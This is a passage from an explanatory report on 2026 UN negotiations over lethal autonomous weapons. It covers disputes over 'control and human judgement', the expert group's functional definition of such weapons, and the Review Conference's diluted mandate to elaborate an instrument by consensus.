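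It is less clear why the United States objected. The Pentagon's 2023 directive has provisions similar to the deleted ones, as *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out. But in June President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise that directive within 90 days, and by late September it had published no new version. The United States may not have wanted to commit to the old rules in a UN text while it was rewriting them, though this is a guess. The Pentagon may instead have thought that existing law was enough, as it had been saying since 2014.

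### Control without a new standard

Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" means that "human" may no longer describe "control". According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The phrase's legal effect is a bigger question. According to the UN transcript, Turkey said on the last afternoon, before the report was final, that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control. It also said that the paragraphs worded with "must" only reflect obligations each state already has, which for Turkey do not include those of Additional Protocol I. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

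Turkey stated its reading in unusual detail, but one state's reading does not bind the others. Russia, however, took a similar position at the preparatory meeting a week later. In a speech that also praised the weapons' humanitarian advantages, it called human control important for compliance with the law, then said that states should decide on the "specific forms and methods" for themselves. On these readings, a government can accept the paragraph on control without changing how it uses its weapons.

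That would disappoint the campaigners who had moved from claiming impossibility to calling for human control, because they wanted a requirement that would hold however good the machines became. The report contains such a requirement, since its wording doesn't depend on what software can do, but two of the governments that agreed to it have declined to accept any specification of how much control it requires.

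### What a weapon "is capable of"

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must result in loss of life and take place without intervention by a person operating the system. The December draft used the simpler wording "can identify, select, and engage".

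Before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood this. The words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the loss of life. A system's intended purpose and primary function don't matter, and the group had considered and rejected wording of that kind. The Phalanx is therefore presumably covered, because it can shoot down a piloted aircraft, even though its makers built it mainly to stop missiles.

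The description excludes weapons sent against a specific target, or a specific group of targets, that people have picked themselves. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation. If officers identify a column of tanks and fire a missile that chooses one of them, the missile would seem to be excluded. A weapon is included if they choose only a class of target, such as hostile radars, and it finds the members of that class itself, as the Harpy does. Delegates argued over this exclusion until late in the session. According to a UN transcript, one objected to adding a condition about the moment of engagement, saying that the essential question was "who determines the target to be engaged".

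In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari considers the result a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't needed to fire it, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In den Bosch told delegates that this means the same thing. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and a distant launcher may fire, and the combination may be different an hour later. Sensors and analysis software might then count as parts of an autonomous weapon just because they could send data to one, and states might have to subject them to legal review.

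Sari writes that it is unclear whether delegates intended this. An advantage of the breadth is that the description might cover the AI agents that worry Davidovic, which sift reports and pick out a truck for the commander, when they feed a weapon that can fire by itself. It would still not cover cases where a commander approves every strike by hand.

The impossibility claim doesn't fit the description, which is entirely about functions. A machine therefore needs no understanding or moral judgement to qualify, and lacking them doesn't make its use unlawful. If the category includes the Phalanx, it is false that no weapon in it can obey the law of war. The ICRC and others had good reasons to want the broadest possible coverage, but no text could combine that coverage with the claim of 2012.

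### The General Assembly's majority

No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, so the Assembly's texts are a better guide to what most governments were willing to say. Its disarmament committee has voted on an autonomous weapons resolution each autumn since 2023. The resolution received 164 votes in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, when the United States joined Russia in voting against. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted in favour on 29 October 2026. The large majority has hardly changed, but Assembly resolutions don't bind states, so voting for one is easier than accepting a protocol.

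The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views. In his report of July 2024, he repeated his call from the year before for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", and it would regulate all the others.

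This sentence can be read in two ways. If the part about compliance is a second condition, the treaty would prohibit only weapons that both lack human control and cannot comply, and Guterres was not claiming that any particular weapon meets both conditions. If that part only describes weapons without human control, he was claiming that all of them are unlawful. Diplomats have mostly encountered the first reading, because the GGE's drafts use "cannot be used in compliance" as a condition. Guterres's own objection is mainly moral. He has long called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant".

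A second resolution, in December 2024, led to two days of consultations in New York the following May. All UN members could attend, including the third or so that have not joined the CCW. But the consultations did not lead to treaty talks either. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin of Reuters in March 2026 that states would realistically miss Guterres's deadline, and that some might pursue a "breakaway" treaty elsewhere if the CCW failed.

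### Do any states still make the claim?

A small sample of what governments said in 2026 contains no impossibility claims. It consists of passages from the UN's transcripts of statements by ten states: Austria, Belgium, Britain, China, France, Greece, Pakistan, Panama, Russia and Turkey. In May 2014, three of the eight states with recorded doubts about compliance had said "cannot" without qualification.

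The two figures were measured differently. The eight states of 2014 were listed because they had raised the subject, while many of the 2026 passages are about drafting and procedure, where nobody would expect a statement about what machines can do. The count is therefore weak evidence that governments have changed their minds, and better evidence that they no longer argued about the claim when working on a text.

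Pakistan is the most revealing of the ten. In 2014 it said that the weapons "cannot be programmed to comply" with the law. In March 2026 its delegate spoke about where to put the agreed elements in the report and how to keep them from disappearing overnight. Pakistan may still believe its 2014 claim, but repeating it would not have helped protect the agreed text.

Among the participants that are not states, the ICRC came closest to the old position. In its paper of August 2026 it found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, whether against civilians or against wounded or surrendering soldiers. This is a hedged claim, limited to weapons aimed at people in realistic situations, and it predicts a risk where *Losing Humanity* had asserted a certainty. The ICRC used it to support adding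 a prohibition on weapons that target people. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are less likely to have become civilian objects by the time of the strike than, for example, a bus that carried soldiers that morning.

Earlier drafts had contained the restriction to military objects, but the chair had removed it by the summer. The ICRC complained that without the two provisions the text would do little about the specific risks of these weapons, but still called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It said this before the deletions of 4 September. On 7 September, Human Rights Watch made the same judgement of the remaining text in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), though it regretted that the report did not fully reflect the progress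 made. Human Rights Watch had brought the impossibility claim to governments in 2012, and now accepted a text without that claim as the basis for a treaty.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Support for a treaty grew quickly in the months around the report. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the middle of the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Stop Killer Robots had published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 a little more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument.

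Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. After Russia delayed the conference on Monday by blocking the agenda, a clear majority backed Schialer's timetable early in the week.

What happened next is known mainly from Magnus Løvold, who followed the conference for a newsletter that openly favours a treaty, and who depended on delegates for what was said behind closed doors. His account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) traces the mandate through one draft after another:

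- By Thursday evening the operative words were all in square brackets, the sign for text in dispute. Someone had proposed "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon the draft provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain.
- During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
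- At about two on Saturday morning the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The parties then agreed to give the GGE 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and to decide only when it is finished whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the instrument's nature, which that mandate left open, is still undecided three years later. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome diluted.

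Technical claims seem to have played no part in the final arguments. The disputed words were "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and none of them depends on how well a machine recognises a civilian. The closest to a dispute about substance was over a sentence on what the instrument would do. In one version it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". This was the same disagreement as in 2014, about whether existing law is enough. Russia said that it was, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. JURIST reports that most participating governments answered that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. That argument is about a gap in the law, and it would hold even if the machines worked very well.

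Somebody may have raised error rates or the limits of software in the closed meetings without Løvold hearing of it, but this would probably have made no difference. Delegates told him that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.
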